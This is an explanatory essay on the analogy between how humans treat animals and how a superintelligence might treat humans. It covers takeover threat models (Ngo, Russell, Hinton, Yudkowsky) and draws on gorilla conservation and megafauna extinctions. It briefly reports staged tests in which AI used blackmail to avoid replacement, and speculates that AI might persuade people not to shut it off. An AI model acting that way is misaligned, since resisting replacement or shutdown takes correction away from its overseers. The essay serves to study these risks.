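# The analogy between how humans treat animals and how a superintelligence might treat humans

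## What the analogy claims and where it comes from

The analogy between how humans treat animals and how a superintelligence might treat humans is an argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Humans are more capable than other animals and have used this advantage to pursue their own goals, which has harmed many animals. Humans hunted some species to extinction, cleared the land that others lived on, and now raise billions of animals in crowded sheds for meat and eggs. Few of the people involved hated animals. If humans build AI systems that are as far beyond them in capability as they are beyond gorillas or chickens, and those systems have goals of their own, humans could be harmed in the same way.

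Versions of this argument go back to 1863. They use different animals and reach different conclusions, and some are more about what AI will do to humans while others are more about what humans are doing to animals. Three terms appear in nearly all modern versions.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and instrumental goals

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Donald Trump, the US president, has recently insisted on "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, objected in a Guardian interview that the word has clearly meant "smarter than people" for at least 20 years, as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reported. The analogy needs this stricter sense because AI in general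 includes systems such as spam filters, which do not surpass humans the way humans surpass chickens.

Hinton (2025) wrote in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* that most experts expect AI to become much smarter than humans at almost everything within 20 years. He cites no survey there, and forecasters disagree a good deal about when this will happen.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers or users want. Hatred of humans would be an unusual kind of misalignment, and hardly anyone who uses the analogy expects it. Suppose a firm trains a system to shorten delivery times, and the system ends up pursuing only that, although the firm also cares about its drivers' sleep and about people crossing the road. While the system is weak, it produces some bad schedules that a manager can correct, but the worry is that it could become too powerful for managers to correct.

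An instrumental goal is something that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Money is the familiar human example. Land, energy and staying in operation help with such a wide range of purposes that agents with very different final goals might all go after them, and AI safety researchers call goals of this sort "instrumentally convergent". Hinton stresses staying in operation: he points out that AI has already used blackmail to prevent its own replacement, and he expects that people won't be able to turn off a much smarter system because it will persuade them not to. (The blackmail happened in staged tests with a fictional company, so it is evidence about what models can do under pressure and weaker evidence about what they do in ordinary use.)

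Instrumental goals also connect AI to the history of wildlife. A farmer drains a marsh to make a field, without considering the frogs that live there.

### Two ways to read the comparison

People put the analogy to two uses, and a speaker can slide from one to the other within a sentence.

On the predictive reading, the analogy implies that a more capable agent with different goals will probably harm a weaker one. This prediction depends on four premises.

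1. A large advantage in capability gives the stronger party control over what happens to the weaker.
2. The stronger party's goals call for things that the weaker party needs, such as its habitat, or for the weaker party's own body or labour.
3. The stronger party does not care enough about the weaker to hold back.
4. A superintelligence would resemble humans in these respects.

We can learn a lot from the animal cases about whether the first three claims are true of humans. The fourth is about machines, so the animal cases can't establish it.

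On the moral reading, the analogy is a test of consistency. A common justification for confining and eating pigs is that humans are more intelligent, or have something that comes with intelligence, like language or long-term plans. The argument adds the principle that a good reason must hold for everyone who stands in the same relation. A superintelligence would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to pigs, so if greater intelligence entitles us to use animals, it would entitle a superintelligence to use us. Most people reject that conclusion, so they have to give up one of the steps or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

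The two readings rest on different assumptions. The moral reading works as a thought experiment even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, so someone who is sure that AI will stay harmless can still feel the force of the consistency test. But it does assume that animals have interests that count, since otherwise there would be nothing to justify. The predictive reading doesn't require this assumption. Someone who believes that chickens feel nothing can still look at a poultry shed and conclude that it is unwise to be the less capable party. Refuting one reading therefore doesn't refute the other. Much of the argument about the analogy overlooks this, as when a critic shows that AI systems will differ from human farmers and takes this to settle whether the farming is acceptable.

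### Ngo's four premises

The most careful statement of the predictive reading comes from Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does well across a broad range of cognitive tasks and not just at one.) Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was dissatisfied with the existing arguments for AI risk and wrote some 15,000 words to work out the best case he could. He starts from the observation that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they control the world to a greater extent than any other species. If AIs become better than humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control, and don't want to obey, then humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He calls this the "second species" argument. The claim he defends is that, without a concerted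 effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

1. Humans build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned with ours. Ngo means by this that they aim at outcomes which are undesirable by human standards, and that they trade off against human goals.
4. The development of such AIs leads to their gaining control of humanity's future.

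In his conclusion, Ngo gives reasons for the later premises. He expects AIs to have large-scale goals because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and because goals learned in training will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. He expects misalignment by default because human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He thinks whether the AIs then gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them when using them, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

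He also ranks the premises. He is most confident that humans will build much more intelligent AIs, then that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. Each of these judgements is conditional on the earlier premises, so the probability of the whole argument is a product:

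P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Ngo doesn't assign probabilities to the steps. If they were 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%, made-up values consistent with his order, their product would be about 30%. A reader can therefore find each step more likely than not and still think the conclusion is probably false. Even so, a 30% chance of losing control over the future would be alarming.

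The animal comparison supports some of these premises much more than others. It bears most on the fourth, because humans are the one clear example of a species that took control of the planet through intelligence. It has no bearing on whether anyone will build a superintelligence. It may mislead on the second premise, the one Ngo trusts least. He notes that human success required not only intelligence but also a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Because humans had both, we can't tell from their history what intelligence would do without the drive. Ngo concedes that his arguments about AI goals might rely too much on anthropomorphism (reading human traits into things that lack them). He replies that it is very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems, since human history is the main reason to expect AGI to matter so much. That seems right, but it justifies using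 the human example only for lack of a better one, so conclusions drawn from it should be treated as highly uncertain.

### From Butler's horses to Hinton's chicken

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", treats machines as a new kingdom of life, selected by their usefulness to humans as plants and animals are by natural selection. Butler argues that humans are building their own successors as the dominant creatures on Earth. In time, he writes, humans will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans.

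Oddly to a modern reader, Butler at first presents this as good news. He says that humans on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that the use of meat has given the lower animals more happiness than it has taken from them. He expects machines to treat humans kindly too, because they depend on humans as humans depend on animals. Machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and trade with other countries were impossible, he argues, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would be as badly off or worse if humans disappeared. He recognizes the weakness in this argument, which is that the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and he observes that machinery already helps to make machinery. In the last lines, he reverses his position and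 calls for the immediate destruction of every machine.

The Press later called this letter the most notable of Butler's contributions and traced its ideas into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel is less comforting than the letter. One passage warns that humans may come to rank no higher beside their own creations than "the beasts of the field" rank beside humans. It describes people who accept this because they expect to be well looked after as acquiescing in a "dishonourable" future.

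The philosopher Nick Bostrom used wild animals rather than tame ones in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the subject to general readers. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on what a machine superintelligence did. Bostrom claims less than Butler about how the weaker party will fare, since humans may treat gorillas well or badly, but the gorillas no longer have the power to decide which. He adds that humans have one advantage over the gorillas, which is that they would build the superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later named the worry about losing this power the "gorilla problem". The physicist Max Tegmark has made a related point with the example of a rhinoceros that humans wiped out without any grudge against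 rhinos.

Hinton supplied the best-known version. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Time (2023) quoted him as saying that AI will get smarter than us and take over, and that "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken." He made the same remark two years later in *Godfather of AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, to describe life "when you're not the apex intelligence". Ryan Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people' to stop it from being switched off*, reported that Hinton expected AI to make humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet, which is very close to Ngo's phrase.

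Hinton doesn't share Butler's trust in dependence. MIT Sloan reported him saying that AI might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He told The Guardian that the chicken comparison describes a serious possibility. According to Common Dreams, he likened the risk to boarding a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would do. He also makes a more hopeful comparison, to a baby that is far less capable than its mother but does well because she cares about it. Hinton suggests that humans may survive if they can make AIs that care about people more than they care about themselves.

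The bleakest version is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have strange preferences and would kill everyone while satisfying them, without malice, because it would have other uses for the planet's matter and energy. They reject the hope that it would keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets. They also dismiss the objection that machines don't really think, replying that the dispute is mostly "between you and your dictionary" (quoted in Heather Shayne Blakeslee's *Welcome to the Nebuchadnezzar*, HxLibraries). For the predictive reading they are right, since what happened to the gorillas' forests depended on what humans could do, not on which theory of human thought is correct.

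The outcome in these versions of the analogy depends on which animal is chosen. Butler's dogs live in comfort, Bostrom's gorillas survive at human discretion, Hinton's chickens exist in enormous numbers and in bad conditions, and Tegmark's rhinos are extinct. Time printed the chicken remark next to Hinton's worry that AI could wipe out humanity, but humans have not come close to wiping out chickens. The claim that a superintelligence would treat us "as we treat animals" therefore does not predict a particular outcome unless it specifies the animal.

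### How much weight it can bear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with a short version of the analogy. He argues that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, and when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says something like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He also says the argument is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as an intuition pump, a story that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it.

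The argument's main weakness is the phrase "second advanced species". Members of a species look after their own survival and compete for space, so a listener who accepts the description has already granted most of Ngo's second premise, the one he finds least secure. The comparison with approaching aliens has the same fault, and Carlsmith notes that it also differs from our situation because "we get to build the aliens in question". Whether building them helps enough is a large, separate question.

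His other reservation is that the story presents a new kind of mind as a threat and a competitor. He would like more room for wonder and for the possibility that some AIs will be fellow creatures whose interests matter. But he doesn't think goodwill protects anyone. His example is Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among the grizzly bears of an Alaskan national park, loved them, and refused to carry bear mace. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith also points out that AIs won't resemble bears. Developers train them to seem human, and a superintelligent one might understand a person better than any friend does. The animal cases are therefore a poor guide to what meeting a superintelligence would be like, though they may be a decent guide to being the weaker party.

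Ngo reaches a similar conclusion from Russell's version of the alien story. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, people should prepare even if they doubted the message and doubted that the aliens were hostile. He warns against taking this argument too far, because he thinks a chance of catastrophe much below 1% would probably mean that the arguments contain some basic confusion, which researchers would need to clear up before doing anything else.

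Whether the analogy is a good intuition pump depends on the details of the animal cases. Gorillas and chimpanzees bear on control, and whether human dominance really came from intelligence or from something that a clever machine might lack. Mammoths, moas and rhinos bear on side effects, and how far a species can destroy another while pursuing something else. Chickens and pigs are the test cases for exploitation, since they are harmed because humans want them alive. Horses and ants bear on usefulness, including what happens to a useful animal once a machine does its job, and why humans don't bargain with creatures that could be useful to them. Whales, protected wildlife and pets bear on restraint. Humans have sometimes held back from harming animals that they could easily have harmed, and any forecast drawn from human conduct has to count those cases too.

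## Gorillas and chimpanzees: whether intelligence decides which species is in control

### Russell's gorilla problem

Stuart Russell described the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. As a result, Russell writes, gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he expects they would tell us they strongly disapprove, if they could. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. The problem would remain even if humans treated every gorilla well, because it is about power.

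Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that humans have power over other species, and over the world in general, because they are intelligent. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. He argues that because humans are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to find a way to keep power permanently over machines much more powerful than they are. He thinks this could go wrong if people gave a very capable machine a fixed objective that left out something they care about, even if the machine never became conscious or invented its own aims. His proposed remedy, which wasn't available to gorillas' ancestors because they didn't design humans, is to build machines that remain uncertain about what humans want and so have a reason to defer to them.

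The first step is the historical claim that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence. We can check this claim. It is easy to confirm that humans have power over gorillas, but much harder to confirm that intelligence is the reason.

### What dependence looks like for gorillas

Western lowland gorillas, one of four recognised subspecies, make up nearly all gorillas. A study of their whole range, summarised in Gorilla Journal's *New Population Estimate for Western Lowland Gorillas*, estimated that there were about 360,000 in 2013 and that the population was falling by 2.7% a year, mostly because of poaching for meat, disease and loss of forest. At that rate, about 300,000 would have remained in 2020, and the population would halve every 25 years. Cross River gorillas, another subspecies, live on the border of Cameroon and Nigeria and may number 250 to 300, according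 to UBC's *A planet without apes?*.

Grauer's gorillas live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Their population has fallen by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026) also describes a collapse, but gives an older and lower estimate of 3,800 in 2015.

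The success story is the mountain gorilla, whose population has grown from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now. The usual total of 1,063 comes from counts in 2015 and 2018. According to a Ugandan official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), preliminary results from a new census show further growth.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) examines what this recovery required, using data on the gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area, but some groups were also habituated, meaning that regular contact had made them used to people. By the end of the study, each habituated group had guards who stayed with it all day and vets who treated its members for snare wounds, lung infections and other conditions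 likely to kill them. The number of habituated gorillas grew by 4.1% a year, while the number of other gorillas, which were protected only by the patrols, fell by 0.7% a year.

Nobody assigned gorillas to the two conditions at random, so other differences between the groups might have contributed. The researchers looked at food supply, group size and chance, and found that none explained much. They attribute up to 40% of the gap to the vets and most of the rest to protection from poachers. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and these staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year, most of them set for antelope. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* also attributes nearly all of the Virunga growth between 2003 and 2016 to the habituated groups.

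Even the gorillas that are doing well depend on protection that humans could stop providing. Senckenberg warns that recent gains could quickly reverse without it. The assessment gives mountain gorillas a recovery score of only 25%, where 100% would mean healthy populations throughout their former range. They are unlikely to regain that range, because people live around the Virunga forest at densities of up to 820 per square kilometre. Berggorilla's *Carrying Capacity of the Virunga Massif for Mountain Gorillas* examines whether the forest already holds as many gorillas as it can support.

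Humans also set the terms of the protection. Tourists pay for much of it, and an assessment described in allAfrica's *Uganda* found that people sometimes herd gorillas towards spots convenient for visitors. Gorillas also suffer from human wars, over which they have no influence. People killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study by Robbins and colleagues, and militias shot 15 of these. Since early 2025 a rebel group has held large parts of Virunga National Park in eastern Congo, which has led to more poaching and deforestation, according to the Los Angeles Times.

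These cases support Russell's claim about dependence, but his phrase "deign to allow" wrongly suggests that a single ruler decides what happens to gorillas. Nobody decided that Grauer's gorillas should decline by 60%. The Congolese wildlife authority wants them alive, while miners, hunters and armed groups have other goals in the same forest. If many powerful AI systems had different goals, humans could be in a similar position, and systems with the goal of protecting them could be unable to do so.

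### The long period before humans dominated

The oldest fossils that palaeontologists commonly assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. For about 96% of the time since the Jebel Irhoud fossils, then, people lived by foraging, usually in small groups, and the species probably numbered no more than a few million. Their brains were about as large as ours. If intelligence were enough to put a species in control of the planet, humans should have gained control much sooner.

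There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer et al., 2018) found that the brain kept changing shape until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so early humans may have thought differently from us in ways that skull size doesn't reveal. Second, foragers could do great damage to other species, especially large animals, long before farming. But neither point explains how much human power has grown in the last few thousand years. People went from stone tools to rifles and chainsaws mainly because their knowledge and population grew. It happened far too quickly for a change in the brain to be the main cause.

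### Children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans are better than other apes at thinking in general or at specific kinds of thinking. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all living in sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under one of several cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find a reward, or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

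On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% correct and orangutans 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using a stick. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. The gap was widest in learning by watching, where most children could copy a solution an experimenter had shown them and very few apes could.

Herrmann's team took this as support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans are born with a special talent for learning from other people, and that most of their later advantage in reasoning about everything else comes from that talent.

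David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that studies of this kind confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had grown up in families with people who pointed at things and showed them how toys worked, while many sanctuary apes are orphans of the bushmeat and pet trades. Only the apes had to learn from a member of another species. These are serious problems for the social scores, and the true social gap could be a good deal smaller than the measured one. They are less serious for the physical scores, where the chimpanzees kept up with the children despite the same disadvantages.

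The children's age also matters. The experiment shows that human toddlers have no large general advantage over chimpanzees in reasoning about objects, which would be surprising if raw problem-solving ability were the whole difference between the species. Human adults would undoubtedly beat adult chimpanzees on hard physical problems, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from another twenty years of brain development.

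### Henrich on cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people tend to copy whoever seems most skilled or successful. Occasionally a copier makes a lucky mistake or a small improvement, and the next generation copies that. After many generations, a group has tools, recipes and rules that no member could have invented alone, and often nobody in the group knows why they work.

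His examples include European explorers who starved in places where other people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from nardoo, a fern that contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in a way that made it safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate nardoo but skipped part of the preparation, grew weaker even though they were eating plenty, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over several thousand years.

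Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this account into a mathematical model. Suppose that N people all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most of them end up worse than that person, by a typical amount α. They also vary, and β measures how widely. With a particular assumption about the shape of that variation, the average change in skill per generation is

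Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The −α term is the skill lost through imperfect copying. The other term is the skill gained because a few of the group's many attempts turn out better than the original. A larger group makes more attempts, so it has a better chance of getting a very good one. If α is seven times β (a made-up ratio), skill stays level in a group of about 600 people, grows in larger groups and declines in smaller ones. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some technologies, such as bone tools, after the rising sea cut them off from Australia.

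Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute this use of the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that its assumptions don't fit how foragers learn and that the archaeological evidence doesn't show the predicted link with population size. If they are right, population size matters less than Henrich thinks, but the nardoo case and others like it would still show that knowledge accumulates.

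Humans may also be less unusual in this respect than they once seemed. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box, and none worked out how to open it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to open it. So chimpanzees can copy a skill they didn't invent. But there is little sign that they keep building one such discovery on another, which is what made humans powerful.

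A defender of Russell's premise can reply that culture requires intelligence. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and they continued for nine months. Gua had much the same access to human culture as the boy did, but she never learned to speak. I find no good way to separate intelligence from culture as causes of human control over other species, because humans needed unusual brains to start accumulating knowledge and needed the accumulated knowledge to gain that control.

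Transpolitica credits technology, strength of numbers and cunning for the fact that humans aren't at the mercy of gorillas, elephants and tigers. Only cunning is a trait of individuals. Russell's premise therefore holds for humanity as a whole, which has far more knowledge and coordination than any group of apes, but it is misleading as a claim about single minds. Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, pointing out that a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember.

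### Whether AI systems can take the cultural route

If humans control other species largely because of accumulated culture, a brilliant machine with no civilisation behind it might pose little danger. The usual reply is that AI systems would start with what our civilisation has learned. Developers already train language models on a large part of what people have written. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race, so that projects would no longer need large numbers of specialists. Ngo lists copying and cultural learning among the ways in which AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

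Copying is also much easier for software. A human takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and their knowledge is lost when they forget or die. A developer can duplicate a trained model exactly, as many times as the available computers allow. In Henrich's equation, exact copying makes α zero, and skill then grows in a group of any size as long as its members vary at all. However, identical copies may not vary enough, since they may all try the same thing and make the same mistakes.

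Hinton stresses how fast copies of an AI could share what they learn. In his Diary Of A CEO interview, he estimated that people convey perhaps ten bits of information a second when they talk, whereas copies of one neural network can exchange trillions by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. This describes training better than what happens afterwards. When a copy works something out while helping a customer, the others don't learn it unless the copy leaves them a written record or the developer trains on the result.

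The reply seems to me to succeed against the hope that AI will need 300,000 years, as humans did.

The delay came from slow reproduction and from copying that lost information, and software avoids both. But the cultural account still changes the forecast, because a capable system would get its power from factories, laboratories, bank accounts and other copies of itself, all of which people currently control. People could notice a system acquiring these things and refuse it access, which gorillas could never do with us. How much this protects people depends on whether they keep refusing when granting access is profitable.

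### Rats and mosquitoes

Humans do not control every less intelligent species. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, but rats still live in nearly every large city. Mosquitoes do far more harm. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria, which mosquitoes carry, killed about 597,000 people in 2023. Mosquito populations have evolved resistance to one insecticide after another.

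These animals survive because they are small, breed quickly, hide well and can live on what humans leave behind. Gorillas have none of these advantages. The habituated females in the study by Robbins and colleagues had about one infant every four years. Like gorillas, humans are large and reproduce slowly, and they also need a great deal of farmland. If survival under a stronger species depends on hiding well and breeding quickly, humans are at a disadvantage.

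The pests' success may also be temporary. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poison bait across South Georgia, a large island in the South Atlantic, and in 2018 the project team declared the island free of rats. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) released mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, into caged populations. The change made females sterile, and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Humans have not tried this in the wild, partly because they worry about side effects and about who may give permission. Some pests therefore survive because humans haven't yet found a way to eradicate them, are unwilling to pay for it, or won't accept the risks.

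Rats and mosquitoes show that greater intelligence doesn't always bring complete control, but they offer humans little comfort because they have no influence over human plans. A rat that thrives in a sewer can't stop the city from replacing the sewer. The example is more worrying with AI in the place of the pest, because people can lose control of software even if it isn't superintelligent. Computer worms have spread across the world against the wishes of much more intelligent people by copying themselves faster than anyone could remove them.

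### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton offered a different exception at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. A baby can't overpower its mother, outwit her or offer her anything in trade, but she gets up at night when it cries. Hinton concluded that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

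The example shows that even when the gap in intelligence is large, whose interests win depends on what the more intelligent party wants. The mother wants her baby to do well, but the baby didn't cause her to want this. Natural selection did, over millions of years, because mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants. No such process links the survival of an AI system to the welfare of humans, so developers would have to produce the concern deliberately and make it last. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Hinton's view that competition between companies, like competition between bands of chimpanzees, won't produce beings that are nice to outsiders, and that nobody puts much effort into making AIs that care about us.

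Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, rejects the idea that researchers are making beings. Lichtenberg also reports that he calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict what actual beings would write. If he is right, we have little reason to expect a model that talks like a devoted mother to be devoted. That would undermine Hinton's remedy more than his warning, because a system without feelings could still take control of things people need.

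"Control" is also too strong a word for what the baby has. It can get its mother to feed it, but it doesn't choose where they live, and she will take it to be vaccinated even if it objects. Parents accept this partly because the child will grow up and make its own decisions. Humans under a caring superintelligence might never get to make theirs. They could be safe and well looked after and still be in the gorillas' position as Russell describes it.

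## Mammoths, moas and rhinos: extinction that nobody set out to cause

Unlike gorillas, most of the very largest land animals that early humans met are extinct. People who warn about AI often cite them to show that one species can wipe out another without meaning to. They are good examples only if humans were responsible, which is clear for New Zealand's giant birds but still debated for North America's mammoths.

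### What disappeared, and when

Fifty thousand years ago, every continent except Antarctica had many species of megafauna, usually defined as animals with an adult weight above about 45 kg. North America had mammoths, mastodons, ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. South America had glyptodonts, armoured relatives of the armadillo that could weigh more than a tonne. Australia had giant kangaroos and a wombat relative the size of a rhino.

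*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), reports that of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinos, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two relatives of domestic cattle. Smaller animals did much better. Very few mammals under 10 kg died out on the continents, and most plants and insects survived. The event was also smaller than people sometimes imply. By comparison, the catastrophe that ended the dinosaurs killed about 75% of all species, on land and in the sea (Lister, 2011, *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*).

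Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, the extinctions began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and a few species lasted until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Island extinctions came later, about 4,000 years ago in the West Indies, 3,000 in New Caledonia, 1,000 in Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand.

This order roughly follows the spread of our species, which reached Australia at least 44,000 years ago, was living across the Americas by 13,000 years ago, and settled New Zealand only about 750 years ago. Africa, where humans evolved, kept most of its large animals. An exception to the pattern is Wrangel Island, off Siberia, where the last woolly mammoths died about 4,000 years ago, a few centuries before the earliest signs of people there.

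### Martin's overkill hypothesis

Paul Martin, an American palaeoecologist, argued from the 1960s onwards that hunters caused the extinctions. As The New York Times (2024) explains, the climate had swung between cold and warm for millions of years, and the megafauna had survived the earlier warm periods but not the latest one. Martin thought the difference was people. The oldest archaeological finds then known from North America, stone spearheads called Clovis points, dated from about the time of the extinctions. The animals had never met humans, so they had few defences against them. By the same reasoning, Africa lost little of its megafauna because the animals there had evolved alongside human hunters.

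Svenning and colleagues think humans were the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, but they reject the most dramatic version of this explanation, "blitzkrieg", in which hunters swept across the Americas and killed off the large animals within a few centuries. Declines often lasted thousands of years, and the sites where people killed megafauna in South America span about 10,000 years, so if hunters were responsible, they usually killed off the animals slowly.

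### The arithmetic of slow overkill

Suppose a herd of 10,000 animals would grow by 2% a year if nobody hunted it, and hunters take 3% a year. The herd then shrinks by about 1% a year, and its size after t years is

N(t) = 10,000 × 0.99^t

After 30 years, about one human generation, the herd has shrunk by a quarter, to roughly 7,400 animals. The last animal dies after about 900 years, though a real herd would probably die out sooner because the last few animals would struggle to find mates. The hunters never take more than three animals in a hundred, and each generation may think of the herd it grew up with as normal.

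The example assumes that the hunted share stays constant, and the result depends heavily on this. If hunters kill a fixed 300 animals a year instead, the loss starts at the same 1% but speeds up, because a smaller herd has fewer young to replace the dead. Its size is then

N(t) = 15,000 − 5,000 × 1.02^t

which reaches zero after about 55 years. On the other hand, hunting may get harder as the animals become scarce. If the hunted share falls in step with the size of the herd, the decline stops at about 6,700 animals, where hunters take 2% a year and the herd's growth replaces them.

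Which version is realistic depends on what else the hunters can eat. If they lived only on mammoths, they would go hungry as the mammoths ran out, and their own numbers would fall, but if they lived mainly on deer and plants, they could go on killing every mammoth they came across until none were left.

John Alroy (2001) built a much more detailed version in *A Multispecies Overkill Simulation of the End-Pleistocene Megafaunal Mass Extinction*, which simulated the first people in North America and 41 species of large plant-eater. The human population grew slowly, and hunters killed whatever animals they met, with no preference for big ones. The big animals were still the most likely to die out, because they breed too slowly to replace their losses. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species survived or died out, and most of the extinctions took over a thousand years.

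The score of 32 out of 41 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 41 species died out and a rule that predicted extinction for all of them would also have scored well. The simulation is more useful for showing that a small number of hunters with ordinary appetites could have caused the extinctions, though it doesn't show that they did.

### Comparing the continents

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, 2014) tested whether humans or climate better explained the extinctions. They listed 177 species of mammals over 10 kg that disappeared worldwide or from a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62, North America 43, Asia 38, Australasia 26, Europe 19 and Africa 18, with some species counted on more than one continent. They then divided the land into 229 countries and regions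 and calculated the proportion of its large mammals that each had lost.

They compared these proportions with changes in temperature and rainfall since the coldest part of the last ice age, and with each region's human history. They sorted the regions by that history into three groups: sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved; places where older kinds of human, such as Neanderthals, lived before our species arrived; and places that had no humans of any kind before our species arrived.

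Human history alone explained 64% of the variation in losses, and climate alone explained 20%. No region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, whereas Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 21 species, just over half its total, although its climate had changed relatively little. Europe and Asia were the only continents where places with larger temperature changes tended to lose more species.

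The 64% figure needs some caution because sorting regions by human history comes close to sorting them by continent, so the analysis would attribute to humans the effects of anything else that sets the Americas and Australia apart from Africa. Sandom and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar climate changes but had opposite extinction outcomes.

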